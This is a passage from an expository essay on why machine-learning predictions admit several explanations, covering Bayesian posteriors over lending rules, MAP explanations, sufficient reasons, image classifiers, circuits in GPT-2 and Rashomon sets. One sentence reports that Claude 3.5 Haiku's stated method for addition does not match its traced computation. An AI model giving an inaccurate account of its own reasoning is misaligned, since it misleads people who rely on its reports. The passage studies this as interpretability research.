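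Some of the variety is real, however. Yallup and colleagues fitted a nine-parameter network to a noisy task in which the right answer depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. They explored the posterior with nested sampling, which handles several separate peaks well, and found 14 prominent ones. A prior that excluded equivalent copies reduced these to two, with no apparent change in the combined predictions. The remaining two peaks were different functions, one of which fitted the training data better while the other did better on new data. This shows that even a tiny network can have more than one plausible function, although the study compared predictions, not attributions.

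Common approximations can miss such a candidate or give it the wrong weight:

- The Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution around a single trained network. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, lists its focus on one peak as a limitation, and warns that variational inference, the method behind BayesNAM, can also collapse. For the bank, this would be like keeping small variations of "if A" and dropping "if B" altogether.
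- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units each time the network makes a prediction. According to *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024), the distribution it implies does not concentrate as data accumulate. Some of the spread in its explanations therefore comes from the dropout rate, and more records will not remove it.
- Ensembles train several networks from different random starts, which helps them find different peaks. The version that Grinwald and colleagues tested, MultiSWAG, then gives every member equal weight. An ensemble with one copy of each lending rule would give "if A and B" a probability of 33% instead of 5.3%.
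- Sampling methods like the one for rule lists approach the true posterior only in the long run, and on a neural network a chain can remain stuck at one peak.

The choice between these methods affects how diverse the learned features are. Grinwald and colleagues found more diversity under dropout at commonly used rates than under MultiSWAG. Since MultiSWAG is the method designed to cover several peaks of the posterior, more diversity is not a sign of a better approximation.

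In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk et al. (2025) tested several common algorithms, including variational inference and the Laplace approximation. They found that the algorithms do not update consistently, and that they forget older data when new data arrive in stages. With exact calculation, the bank reaches 89.0% for "if A" whatever order its records come in. With an approximate posterior, the preferred explanation could depend on that order. In their 2025 version, Bykov and colleagues rightly claim only to show how explanations vary under an approximate posterior, not to have found the network's true strategies.

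### The prior and the missing rule

Even an exact posterior depends on choices made before seeing the data. Suppose a loan officer thinks jobs matter more, and gives "if A" a prior of 60% and the other two rules 20% each. The same records now produce posteriors of 73.0%, 24.3% and 2.7%. The odds of "if A" against "if B" are still 3 to 1, as in the prior, because the two rules fit the records equally well. More data can overwhelm the prior here only if it includes borrowers who have one feature without the other. Without such borrowers, the officer's opinion will always determine which explanation is most probable.

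The list of candidate rules matters even more. The bank never considered the rule "if A or B", which predicts repayment for anyone with a job or savings. This rule was right about both borrowers who had only one feature, so its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With equal priors on all four rules, the posteriors are 9% for "if A", 9% for "if B", 1% for "if A and B" and 81% for "if A or B". For the applicant with both features, "if A or B" gives job and savings ½ each, as "if A and B" does, so the probability of that explanation rises from 5.3% to 82%. The predicted chance of repayment for an applicant with only a job also rises to 82%, so the bank would now approve her.

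The omission doesn't show in the posteriors, because Bayes' rule makes them add up to 1 over whatever candidates are included. Checking how probable the data are under each rule might reveal it. Under the best of the three original rules, the two decisive records together had a probability of only 9%, which is low enough that a careful analyst would look for a fourth rule.

More data can make the problem worse. In the California housing model, the curves disagreed where the model was too simple, so the fault was visible. A bank that had considered only the three original rules might get no such warning. Suppose its records contained eight borrowers with just one of the features, five with only a job and three with only savings, and all eight repaid. The fourth rule, "if A or B", predicts all eight outcomes, while "if A" is wrong about three and "if B" about five. Without the fourth rule,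 the posterior of "if A" would be 98.8%, and the bank would report with near certainty that it approved the applicant because of her job. If three borrowers had only a job and five had only savings, it would be just as sure that the reason was her savings.

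## Several hidden causes for one observation

The bank was unsure which lending rule to believe. A doctor can face a similar difficulty even with a single, undisputed model, because the model may include causes she cannot observe. The posterior is then a distribution over hidden variables, such as diseases, instead of over models.

Suppose one patient in ten has flu and one in five has an allergy, independently of each other. A patient coughs exactly when they have at least one of the two. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each combination before the doctor hears the cough. The cough rules out having neither condition, so dividing the chances of the other three combinations by their total, 0.28, gives their posterior probabilities.

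| Causes present | Before the cough | After the cough | After the cough, with three kinds of allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0% | 0% |
| Allergy alone | 0.18 | 64% | 21% for each kind |
| Flu alone | 0.08 | 29% | 29% |
| Both | 0.02 | 7% | 2% for each kind |

Allergy alone is the most probable explanation, but a doctor who always gave it would be wrong 36% of the time.

Explaining the cough is different from explaining the doctor's opinion. An allergy can explain why the patient coughs, while the cough helps explain why the doctor suspects an allergy. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, give the similar example of wet grass, which is a good reason to believe that it rained last night but did not cause the rain. The model also uses the hidden causes to make predictions. If the patient takes a perfectly accurate allergy test, the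 model predicts a positive result with a probability of 71%, the sum of the probabilities of "allergy alone" and "both".

### Explaining away

The cough raises the probability of flu from 10% to 36%. If the doctor then learns that the patient has an allergy, the probability falls back to 10%. The allergy is enough to cause the cough, so the cough is no longer evidence of flu. Statisticians call this explaining away. Conversely, if a test rules out an allergy, flu becomes certain. Flu and allergy don't influence each other in this model, and they become linked only because either could explain the cough.

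The probability of flu returns all the way to 10% because an allergy always causes a cough in this example. If an allergy caused a cough only half the time, the probability of flu would be 53% given the cough alone, and 18% once the doctor learned of the allergy. The doctor would still have some reason to suspect flu, since the allergy might not have caused the cough.

### The most probable explanation and MAP

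Chajewska and Halpern trace one influential definition to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On this view, an explanation is a complete description of the world in which the observation holds, and the best one is the description with the highest posterior probability. This is the most probable explanation:

h* = argmaxₕ P(h | e)

Here e is the observation, h is a joint assignment of values to all the hidden variables, and argmax picks the h with the highest probability. For the cough, h* is "allergy, no flu".

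People often care about only some of the hidden variables. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, give the example of a faulty system, where the question is which components have failed and not what signals passed between them. The maximum a posteriori hypothesis, or MAP, is the most probable assignment of the chosen variables after summing over the others:

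q* = argmax_q Σᵣ P(q, r | e)

where q assigns values to the chosen variables and r to the remaining hidden ones.

Both problems are hard in large networks. A computer can score a complete description by multiplying one entry from each variable's table, but 100 yes-or-no variables allow about 10³⁰ descriptions. Deciding whether any of them exceeds a given probability is NP-complete, meaning a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For MAP, even checking a proposed answer can be slow, because the computer has to sum over every setting of the variables left out. Park and Darwiche prove that the corresponding decision problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that researchers believe is considerably harder than NP. They also show that MAP stays NP-complete in polytrees, networks with at most one path between any two variables, where the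 most probable explanation is easy to find. Guaranteeing an approximate answer within any given factor of the best is also NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case, and many actual networks are manageable. Kwisthout and Schroeder (2024), in *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables*, used the Andes network, which has 223 yes-or-no variables. Finding the exact MAP for five of them took about 0.16 seconds on a desktop computer.

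### Dividing one cause into several

Now suppose the doctor's software distinguishes allergies to pollen, dust and pets. They are equally common, and no patient has more than one. Nothing about the patient has changed, but the 64% for allergy alone is split into three explanations of 21% each. Flu alone, still at 29%, becomes the most probable explanation.

The prediction for the allergy test stays at 71%. The software's best explanation of the cough would therefore be "flu, no allergy", even though it predicts that an allergy test will probably be positive.

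MAP avoids this if the doctor asks only about flu. Summing over the kinds of allergy gives 64% for no flu and 36% for flu, however finely the software divides the allergies. Park and Darwiche warn that the most probable explanation, restricted to the variables of interest, usually differs from the MAP for those variables, and here the two give opposite answers about flu. But if the doctor asks about both flu and the kind of allergy, the MAP answer is also flu alone.

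Choosing the most probable value of each variable separately can be even worse. The most probable value for flu is "absent", and for allergy it is "none", at 29%, compared with 24% for each kind of allergy, including cases where the patient also has flu. Together, these values would mean that the patient has neither condition, which is impossible given the cough.

This is an old problem in the field. *Relevant Explanations* (Shimony, 2013) describes a man named Jack who turns up at some train tracks. He either went there deliberately or was kidnapped, which is 50 times less likely. If the model also records which of 99 equally likely methods he used to go there deliberately, each method has only 1/99 of the probability of going deliberately. Kidnapping then becomes the most probable explanation.

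*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) discusses another of Shimony's examples, in which Mr Smith survives his holiday. If the model treats hiking as a single option, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If it lists 100 similar trails separately, the most probable explanation is that he was ill and stayed at home. That explanation has a probability of only 15%, while the same model gives an 84% chance that he was healthy. Yuan and colleagues object that an explanation should not change completely just because someone refined the model.

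The calculations are correct in all these examples. Flu alone is more probable than a pollen allergy alone. The mistake is to treat the most probable of several very specific descriptions as the answer to a broader question, such as whether the patient has an allergy. We can use probability to rank the descriptions on a list, but not to choose how detailed they should be.

### Repairs and their costs

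A simple remedy is to show the k most probable explanations instead of one. With k = 4, the doctor sees flu at 29% and the three allergies at 21% each, and can add up the allergy probabilities herself. If the software distinguished a hundred kinds of allergy, she would need a much longer list.

A list of the m best explanations may also contain many near-copies. Kwisthout (2018), in *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks*, compares this to ten search results that all lead to the same website. He considers the task of finding an explanation that is among the m best but differs from the best one in at least d variables. This task is NP^PP-hard, so it is at least as hard as finding the best explanation. According to earlier work he cites, finding the exact m-th best explanation is in a higher complexity class.

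Shimony's solution is to let an explanation name a group of values, such as "pollen, dust or pets". The group must correspond to a natural concept on a list that someone supplies, and its effect must have the same probability whichever member is present. The second condition stops the method from choosing the empty explanation "anything happens". For the cough, "some allergy" qualifies and beats flu by 71% to 36%. However, if a pollen allergy caused a cough only 99% of the time, the group would no longer qualify. Shimony suggests accepting approximate equality, but then someone has to decide how close the probabilities must be.

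Yuan and colleagues instead change how they score explanations. Their most relevant explanation can mention some of the chosen variables and leave out the rest. It is the explanation x with the highest generalized Bayes factor:

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

This is also the factor by which the observation multiplies the odds of x. With a single kind of allergy, "allergy" scores 1/0.1 = 10, because a cough is certain with an allergy and has a 10% chance without one. "Flu" scores 1/0.2 = 5. Adding an unnecessary detail lowers the score. "Allergy, no flu" scores 8.2, and "allergy, and a coin landed heads" scores 5. A measure based only on P(e | x) would give all of these the maximum score of 1. Chajewska and Halpern criticise measures that depend on P(e | x) for this reason.

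The score also discounts causes that were already probable before the observation. Yuan and colleagues test it on a well-known network for lung disease. When a patient has an abnormal X-ray, the published scores and probabilities imply that bronchitis is slightly more probable than lung cancer, at about 51% against 49%. But bronchitis scores only 1.3, because it already had a probability of 45% before the X-ray and does not directly affect the image. Lung cancer scores 16.4. Tuberculosis scores 9.7, although its probability after the X-ray is only about 9%. The score measures how strongly the observation supports a cause, not the probability that the patient has the disease.

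To produce a varied list, Yuan and colleagues drop any explanation that has a better-scoring version with more or fewer details. They tested this on an electric circuit with four gates, A to D, where a current flows even though it shouldn't. Without this step, the four highest-scoring explanations are all versions of "B and C are defective" that differ only in whether they add that A or D is working. With it, the list contains three different faults: B and C, A alone, and B and D. The scores also reflect explaining away, since a defect in A scores 39.4 by itself but only 1.03 once B and C are known to be defective.

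Yuan and colleagues' method handles Mr Smith's holiday better. It explains his survival by "healthy", with the same score, whether the model has one hiking option or 100 trails. But if he dies, separating the trails changes the explanation from "unhealthy and hiking" to just "unhealthy". The method also does not solve the cough problem. After allergy is split, each kind scores about 4.4 while flu still scores 5, so the most relevant explanation changes from allergy to flu. Allowing "some allergy" as an explanation would prevent this change, because it would still score 10, but Yuan and colleagues deliberately exclude such groups. They argue, reasonably, that n causes would give 2ⁿ possible groups, with no clear way to choose between them.

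### Which unknowns could change the explanation

Another approach keeps the best explanation and looks for information that could overturn it. Kwisthout (2022), in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, calls an explanation MAP-independent of an unobserved variable if it would remain the best whatever the variable's value. "No flu", the best answer about flu after a cough, is not MAP-independent of the allergy test result, because a negative result would make flu certain. "No flu" would remain the best answer if the result were positive, which has a probability of 71%. Researchers call this the same-decision probability, and the doctor can use it to judge how much the missing test matters.

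Even an unsurprising result can change the best explanation. In one of Kwisthout's examples, condition A is 48% likely, so its absence is the best explanation. An unobserved component B is 60% likely to be working normally. If someone checks B and finds it normal, the probability of A rises to 60%, and A becomes the best explanation. A doctor or engineer told only that A was "probably absent" would not know that a routine check could reverse the conclusion.

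Checking the unknowns one by one can miss such cases. Kwisthout gives a second example with two unobserved variables, B and E. Learning B alone never raises the probability of A above 42%, and learning E alone never raises it above 44%, but it is 60% when B and E are both present. A complete check must try every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no variable. Kwisthout proves that a decision version of the problem is complete for co-NP^PP, the counterpart of the class for MAP.

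Kwisthout has also tried to use relevance to make MAP faster. His "most frugal explanation" method sums over the variables that matter, gives the others random values, and repeats this several times. It then returns the explanation it found most often. Kwisthout and Schroeder tested it on four standard networks. On Barley, a network about growing malting barley, having the method work out which variables mattered during the search brought the total time to about 2,420 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for exact MAP. When they supplied that information in advance, the method was about as fast as exact MAP, but on the Andes network it got an average of 0.56 of the five variables wrong. They call the results inconclusive, partly because their software calculated MAP inefficiently. For now, knowing which variables matter seems more useful for explaining a conclusion than for reaching it faster.

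### Reasoning chains as hidden variables

A language model often writes out some reasoning before it answers. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat this text as a hidden variable between the question and the answer. For a question x, a chain of reasoning z and an answer y, Bayes' rule gives

P(z | x, y) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) / P(y | x)

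A chain has a high posterior probability if the model is likely to write it and likely to give the answer y after it. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so Hu and colleagues trained the model to produce chains in proportion to that probability. This method aims to preserve several high-scoring chains, whereas training that only maximises a score tends to favour one. *FlowRL* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pursued a similar aim in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and reported more varied solutions to mathematical problems.

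A version of the allergy problem also arises here. The same argument can be worded in thousands of ways, and each wording is a separate text with its own small probability. The most probable text can therefore be one that makes an argument with only a few natural wordings, even if another argument is more probable overall. Avoiding this would require grouping texts that make the same argument, and therefore deciding when two arguments are the same.

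A chain with a high posterior also may not match the computation that produced the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook explanation of its addition makes the answer 95 very likely, so it could have a high posterior even though it doesn't match the traced computation. The formula measures how well a text leads to the answer, not whether the model used that reasoning.

### Scientist AI

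*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and applies Bayesian reasoning to theories of the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions using the different theories and their probabilities. The theories would be hidden causes of the data, much as flu and allergy are of the cough.

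Bengio and colleagues argue that this would make the system easier to interpret, because people could examine the theories behind an answer. They also expect it to be less overconfident than a system that commits to a single theory. The paper is a research plan and does not present a working Scientist AI. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the work.

If the system works as intended, people could see which theories support an answer and how probable each one is. They would still have to decide how to group the theories. A system that displayed only the most probable theory could show flu even when various allergies together held most of the probability. Giving simpler theories a higher prior would not settle how to group them, because how simple a theory looks depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single word for "allergy", one short theory can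 cover what would take three theories in another language.

The words in a theory may also not mean what they appear to mean. Suppose a system learns a variable labelled "allergy" that actually tracks the pollen season. Its predictions could be accurate for most patients, and its explanations would be easy to read. The error might show up only when someone with a pet allergy started coughing in winter.

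## Several correct explanations of one fixed model

So far, the extra explanations have come from uncertainty about which lending rule to believe or which hidden cause was present. Suppose the bank now settles on one rule, "if A or B", and approves anyone with a steady job or savings. The applicant with both still has two explanations for her approval, and both are certain. Her job alone was enough, and so were her savings.

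### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts about a case that fixes the model's output, whatever the other facts are. Write f(x) for the output for case x. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for f(x) if

1. f(z) = f(x) for every case z that agrees with x on all the features in S, and
2. no smaller set contained in S also meets condition 1.

"Smallest" means that the set contains no unnecessary facts, though another sufficient reason for the same output may contain fewer. Lorini (2022) calls the same idea an "abductive explanation" in *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems*.

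Under "if A or B", the set {job} meets condition 1 because the bank approves both (1,0) and (1,1). It meets condition 2 because the only smaller set is the empty one, and the bank refuses (0,0). The same argument works for {savings}. The set {job, savings} also guarantees approval, but it fails condition 2.

| Rule | Sufficient reasons for approving (1,1) | Sufficient reasons for refusing (0,0) |
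|---|---|---|
| if A | {job} | {no job} |
| if A and B | {job, savings} | {no job} and {no savings} |
| if A or B | {job} and {savings} | {no job, no savings} |

The last two rules give the approved applicant the same Shapley values, but under "if A or B" she could lose either her job or her savings and keep her approval, while under "if A and B" she needs both. So the explanation distribution depends on the type of explanation. When the bank considered all four rules, "if A or B" had a posterior of 81% and "if A" had 9%, so the probability that her job was a sufficient reason is 90%. The probability for her savings is also 90%. These add up to more than 100% because both can be sufficient reasons at once.

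Every output of a fixed rule has at least one sufficient reason, because the full set of facts guarantees the output, and one can remove facts from that set until removing any other would break the guarantee. Lorini compares this to Spinoza's principle that everything must have a cause or reason. In Lorini's loan example, the bank approves people who have a permanent job, or who have both a high salary and EU citizenship. An applicant with all three has two sufficient reasons of different sizes, {job} and {salary, citizenship}.

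Lorini also shows that the principle fails for someone who doesn't know the rule. Bob has a high salary but no permanent job and no EU citizenship, and the bank refuses him. As far as he knows, the bank may be using the rule above, or it may approve only people with permanent jobs. Under the first rule the reason for his refusal is {no job, no citizenship}, and under the second it is {no job}. No set is a sufficient reason under both rules, so Bob can't be certain of any reason for the refusal, even though he is certain of the refusal itself.

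A short rule can have a huge number of sufficient reasons. Suppose a bank runs ten checks, and an applicant can pass each one with either of two documents. An applicant who submits all 20 documents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons for approval, since each reason picks one document per check. If the bank instead approves anyone with at least 10 of the 20 documents, the same applicant has 184,756. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives a similar example, a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. It uses Sperner's theorem to show that the number of sufficient reasons under a rule with n features is at most the number of ways to choose half of those features.

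### Multiple explanations of images

Chockler and colleagues looked for several explanations of what real image classifiers do. They started from Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality. In this theory, a set of facts causes an outcome if changing those facts, perhaps while holding some others fixed, would have changed the outcome, and no smaller part of the set meets this condition. An explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome in every situation under consideration and includes at least part of an actual cause.

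For an image, the situations are all the versions of it with some pixels covered by a masking colour. If pixels are assumed not to influence each other, an explanation is simply a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's top label when the masking colour covers all the others.

This test is weaker than the one for sufficient reasons, which requires the prediction to hold whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank approves people who have a job and no debts, and the masking value for debts is zero. "She has a job" would then pass as an explanation, although it doesn't guarantee approval for someone in debt.

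Their program, MULTEX, searches in four steps:

- It ranks the pixels by responsibility, which is 1/k for a pixel whose smallest actual cause contains k pixels. Under "if A or B", the applicant's job has a responsibility of ½, because she would have to lose both her job and her savings to be turned down. Exact values are too hard to compute for images, so MULTEX estimates them by masking large random blocks and then subdividing the ones that matter.
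- It places a circular "searchlight" at random and shows the classifier only the pixels inside. If the label changes, it widens the circle a few times and then moves it towards an area with higher responsibility.
- When a circle preserves the label, it rebuilds the explanation from the pixels inside, adding the most responsible first until the label returns.
- It keeps as many explanations as it can without exceeding a chosen limit on overlap.

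Chockler and colleagues ran MULTEX on about 3,900 ImageNet photographs with three classifiers, allowing no overlap. Their counts give these shares of images with more than one explanation:

| Classifier | Any confidence in the top label | At least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 31% | 5% |

Most images have several explanations for ResNet50 if a patch only has to keep the top label, but very few do for the vision transformer under the stricter standard. The ban on overlap lowers the counts. They may also depend on the masking colour, since a mostly blank picture is an unusual input for a classifier.

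The extra explanations can reveal mistakes. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "tennis racket", and MULTEX found three separate patches that were each enough for the label. Two included part of the racket and gave a confidence of about 0.23 each. The third was part of the player's shorts and gave 0.25. A developer who saw only one of the first two would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

An earlier program, SAG, can return far more explanations, but the counts aren't directly comparable because SAG uses a looser definition. It accepts any region for which the classifier gives the original label enough confidence, even if the classifier scores another label higher. When Chockler and colleagues set SAG's threshold close to zero, ResNet50 ranked the original label first for only about 2% of SAG's ImageNet explanations.

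Chockler and colleagues also cite a user study by Shitole and colleagues, who developed SAG. As Chockler and colleagues summarize it, people valued having several explanations, which made them more confident in the classification and gave them more insight into the model's reasoning. The added confidence is a mixed benefit, because someone who saw the patch of shorts ought to become less confident in the classifier.

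### When methods answer different questions

Two explanation methods often give different results for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this "the disagreement problem". Some of it is not really disagreement, because the methods answer different questions. For the applicant with a job and savings under "if A or B", three reasonable questions have three different answers:

| Question about the feature | Job | Savings |
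|---|---|---|
| How much does the output fall if she loses only this? | 0 | 0 |
| How much does the output rise if someone with neither gains only this? | 1 | 1 |
| What is the average effect of adding it, over both orders (the Shapley value)? | ½ | ½ |

All six numbers are correct. The rows would seem contradictory to someone who misread the first as "neither feature matters" and the second as "each feature did everything." The two sufficient reasons, by contrast, both answer the same question of which facts were enough.

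The same thing happens inside neural networks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The model depends on a signal from these neurons, but the signal is nearly the same for every question, so Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about a particular city. A researcher who tried only the first intervention might have concluded that the neurons store the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

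Other disagreements involve errors, such as the sampling noise in LIME and KernelSHAP. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects worse cases. Some image attribution maps still look plausible after researchers randomize the model's weights, and others can change completely while the prediction stays the same. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

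*Dead Salmons* separates four problems: noisy estimates, explanations that fit the model badly, several explanations that fit equally well, and measurements of something other than what the researcher claims to measure. More sampling helps with the first, and a clearer statement of the question helps with the last. The applicant's two sufficient reasons are an example of the third problem, and neither remedy would eliminate one of them.

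### Circuits inside a network

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out some task. Suppose a small network has two hidden units that each detect a steady job, and its output is "approve" if either unit is active. The network approves anyone with a steady job (the rule "if A"), so the approved applicant has only one sufficient reason. But the network has two circuits for the approval because either hidden unit is enough to produce it, which philosophers call overdetermination.

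Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in 2025, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits, several interpretations and several matches between algorithm and network could all meet the field's usual criteria at once, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). *Dead Salmons*, which three of the same researchers co-wrote, notes that such exhaustive searches found incompatible explanations even for random networks. This suggests that multiple explanations arise partly because the criteria are too easy to satisfy, not only because trained networks contain redundant parts.

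Because toy networks might be unusual, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, an early language model, for circuits that complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to …". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in the two circuits combined. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three.

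Neither circuit can simply replace the other. When Chen and colleagues removed either one, the rest of the network was right only about 46% of the time, even though it still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's connections. A circuit that can do the task alone may fail if it loses a few connections or if other connections left in the network interfere with it, and it may not be what the whole network relies on.

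It's also unclear whether different circuits amount to different explanations. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits had different connections, but connections specific to one group of words usually worked for the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections that most of the word groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a difference in computation, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

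In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that this holds generally. Mahale extracted circuits for the name task from GPT-2 under thousands of combinations of published settings, then turned each one into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. The circuits did not seem interchangeable either, because their behaviour agreed barely more often than chance.

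The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the extraction method fixed and varied the input, while Mahale varied the method, including the measure of success, so some of the settings addressed different questions. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits disagreed most in their behaviour, so some may be poor descriptions. But even among circuits of equal size, statements about the layer alone differed for 27.1% of pairs. Mahale's study covers one model and one task.

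Yavuz tested the uniqueness of circuits more directly by trying every subset of a small group of neurons. One question about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", but a model must first work out that the main character is Simba. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" changed the answer to "Simba". Across three models, overwriting neurons in this way changed the answer to 28 questions. For 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, and 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

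Each of Chen and colleagues' circuits can produce the right answer alone, just as either a job or savings can lead to approval under the rule "if A or B". Yavuz's subsets are alternatives in a different sense, because any one of them can make the answer wrong, just as losing either feature can lead to refusal under "if A and B".

The safest conclusion is that finding a circuit shows that it exists, but not that it is the only one (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). Researchers often don't mention this limit. *Position* (2026), a paper on the field's hidden assumptions, notes that a well-known study of the name task in GPT-2 did not state whether its circuit covered every causal pathway.

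### Is the complete list a single explanation?

One could object that there is only one explanation. The approved applicant has two sufficient reasons, but perhaps the explanation is the single complete list of them.

This is a strong objection. Once the rule, the features and the definition of a reason are fixed, the list is unique. The list also shows what would reverse the decision, because any such change must undermine every reason on it. A long list can sometimes be described briefly. For example, the sentence "She had all 20 documents and needed any 10" covers all 184,756 reasons.

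However, the list depends on how the bank describes its applicants. If it records cash and shares separately and accepts either as savings, an applicant with a job, cash and shares has three sufficient reasons instead of two, even though only the description has changed, as with the three kinds of allergy.

The list of sufficient reasons can also omit how the model reached its output. Suppose two programs both test whether an applicant has a job or savings. One checks for a job first, the other checks for savings first, and each stops once a check succeeds. They make the same decision for every applicant, so their lists are identical. But for an applicant with both, the first program never checks her savings and the second never checks her job. If faithfulness means describing the reasoning that produced the prediction, the list is incomplete for both programs.

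Adding the steps of the computation would fix this, but for a large network the result could be as hard to read as the network itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states formally that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one, and that interpretations at different levels of detail will differ. The complete account of "if A or B" is short enough to give to the applicant, but someone explaining GPT-2 has to decide what to leave out.

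The objection works less well for a Bayesian model. Under the single rule "if A or B", the statements "her job was enough" and "her savings were enough" are both true, so it makes sense to list them together. But when the bank was unsure which of its three original rules was right, the first statement was true only under "if A" and the second only under "if B". Simply listing both would hide that at most one could be true.

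## Equally accurate models that give different reasons

Most developers never calculate a posterior. They train many models, measure how well each one predicts, and deploy one of the best. The models they reject may be just as accurate but give different reasons for the same prediction. The bank had the same problem with its lending rules, but it at least had a probability for each rule.

### Rashomon sets and underspecification

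In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several witnesses give coherent but incompatible accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) summarises his concern that if several models fit the data equally well but imply different explanations, it is unclear which explanation to prefer. According to *Can we Agree?* (2023), the term in machine learning refers to near-optimal models that may base their predictions on different sets of features.

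The Rashomon set contains every model of a given class whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the loss of model f, L* is the lowest loss in the class, and ε is the margin. Definitions differ in what a model is compared with. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses the best model on the data, while *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) mainly uses a reference model. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) compares models in pairs and puts two in the same set if they perform similarly on every chosen measure. With pairwise comparison and a margin of one percentage point, a model with 89.2% accuracy belongs with one at 90% and with one at 88.4%, but those two differ by 1.6 points, so they do not belong with each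 other.

For a few classes of model, researchers can describe the whole set of equally accurate models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) mentions small decision trees, where a computer can list the whole set, and linear models, where the set forms an ellipsoid around the best model. For neural networks, researchers usually train many networks and keep the good ones, so the result also depends on how they trained the networks.

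Underspecification is narrower than the Rashomon effect. A developer fixes the training data, the type of model and all its settings, and still gets a different model each time because training uses random numbers. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel describe both as sources of explanatory multiplicity in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022). Explanatory multiplicity means that about equally good models give different local explanations of the same input, while predictive multiplicity means that they give different predictions. Brunet and colleagues worry most about contradictions, where a feature raises a person's predicted risk in one model and lowers it in another.

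### How the set relates to the posterior

A Rashomon set and a posterior both keep several models, but the set treats all its members alike. If the loss is the average log loss, there is a simple conversion between the two. The log loss on one case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model with average loss L over n cases therefore gave the whole dataset a probability of exp(−nL). With equal priors, a model whose average loss is d above the best has this posterior weight relative to the best:

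P(model | data) / P(best | data) = exp(−nd)

For d = 0.01, the relative weight is 0.37 with 100 cases and 0.000045 with 1,000. A developer using a margin of 0.01 would keep the model both times, although it has almost no posterior weight with 1,000 cases. To keep only models with at least a twentieth of the best model's weight, the developer would need a margin of ln(20)/n, which is 0.03 for 100 cases and 0.003 for 1,000.

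Many models with tiny individual weights can together outweigh the best model. Suppose that, with 1,000 cases, the best model gives an applicant's job as the reason, while 100,000 others, each worse by 0.01, give her savings. Together, the others have 4.5 times the best model's weight, so the probability that savings are the reason is 82%. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* accounts for such groups by measuring the volume of the Rashomon set, optionally weighted by a prior. *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026) treats the set as a group of high-posterior models and notes that averaging over it alone leaves out part of the Bayesian average. It proposes using the set only as a starting point for sampling.

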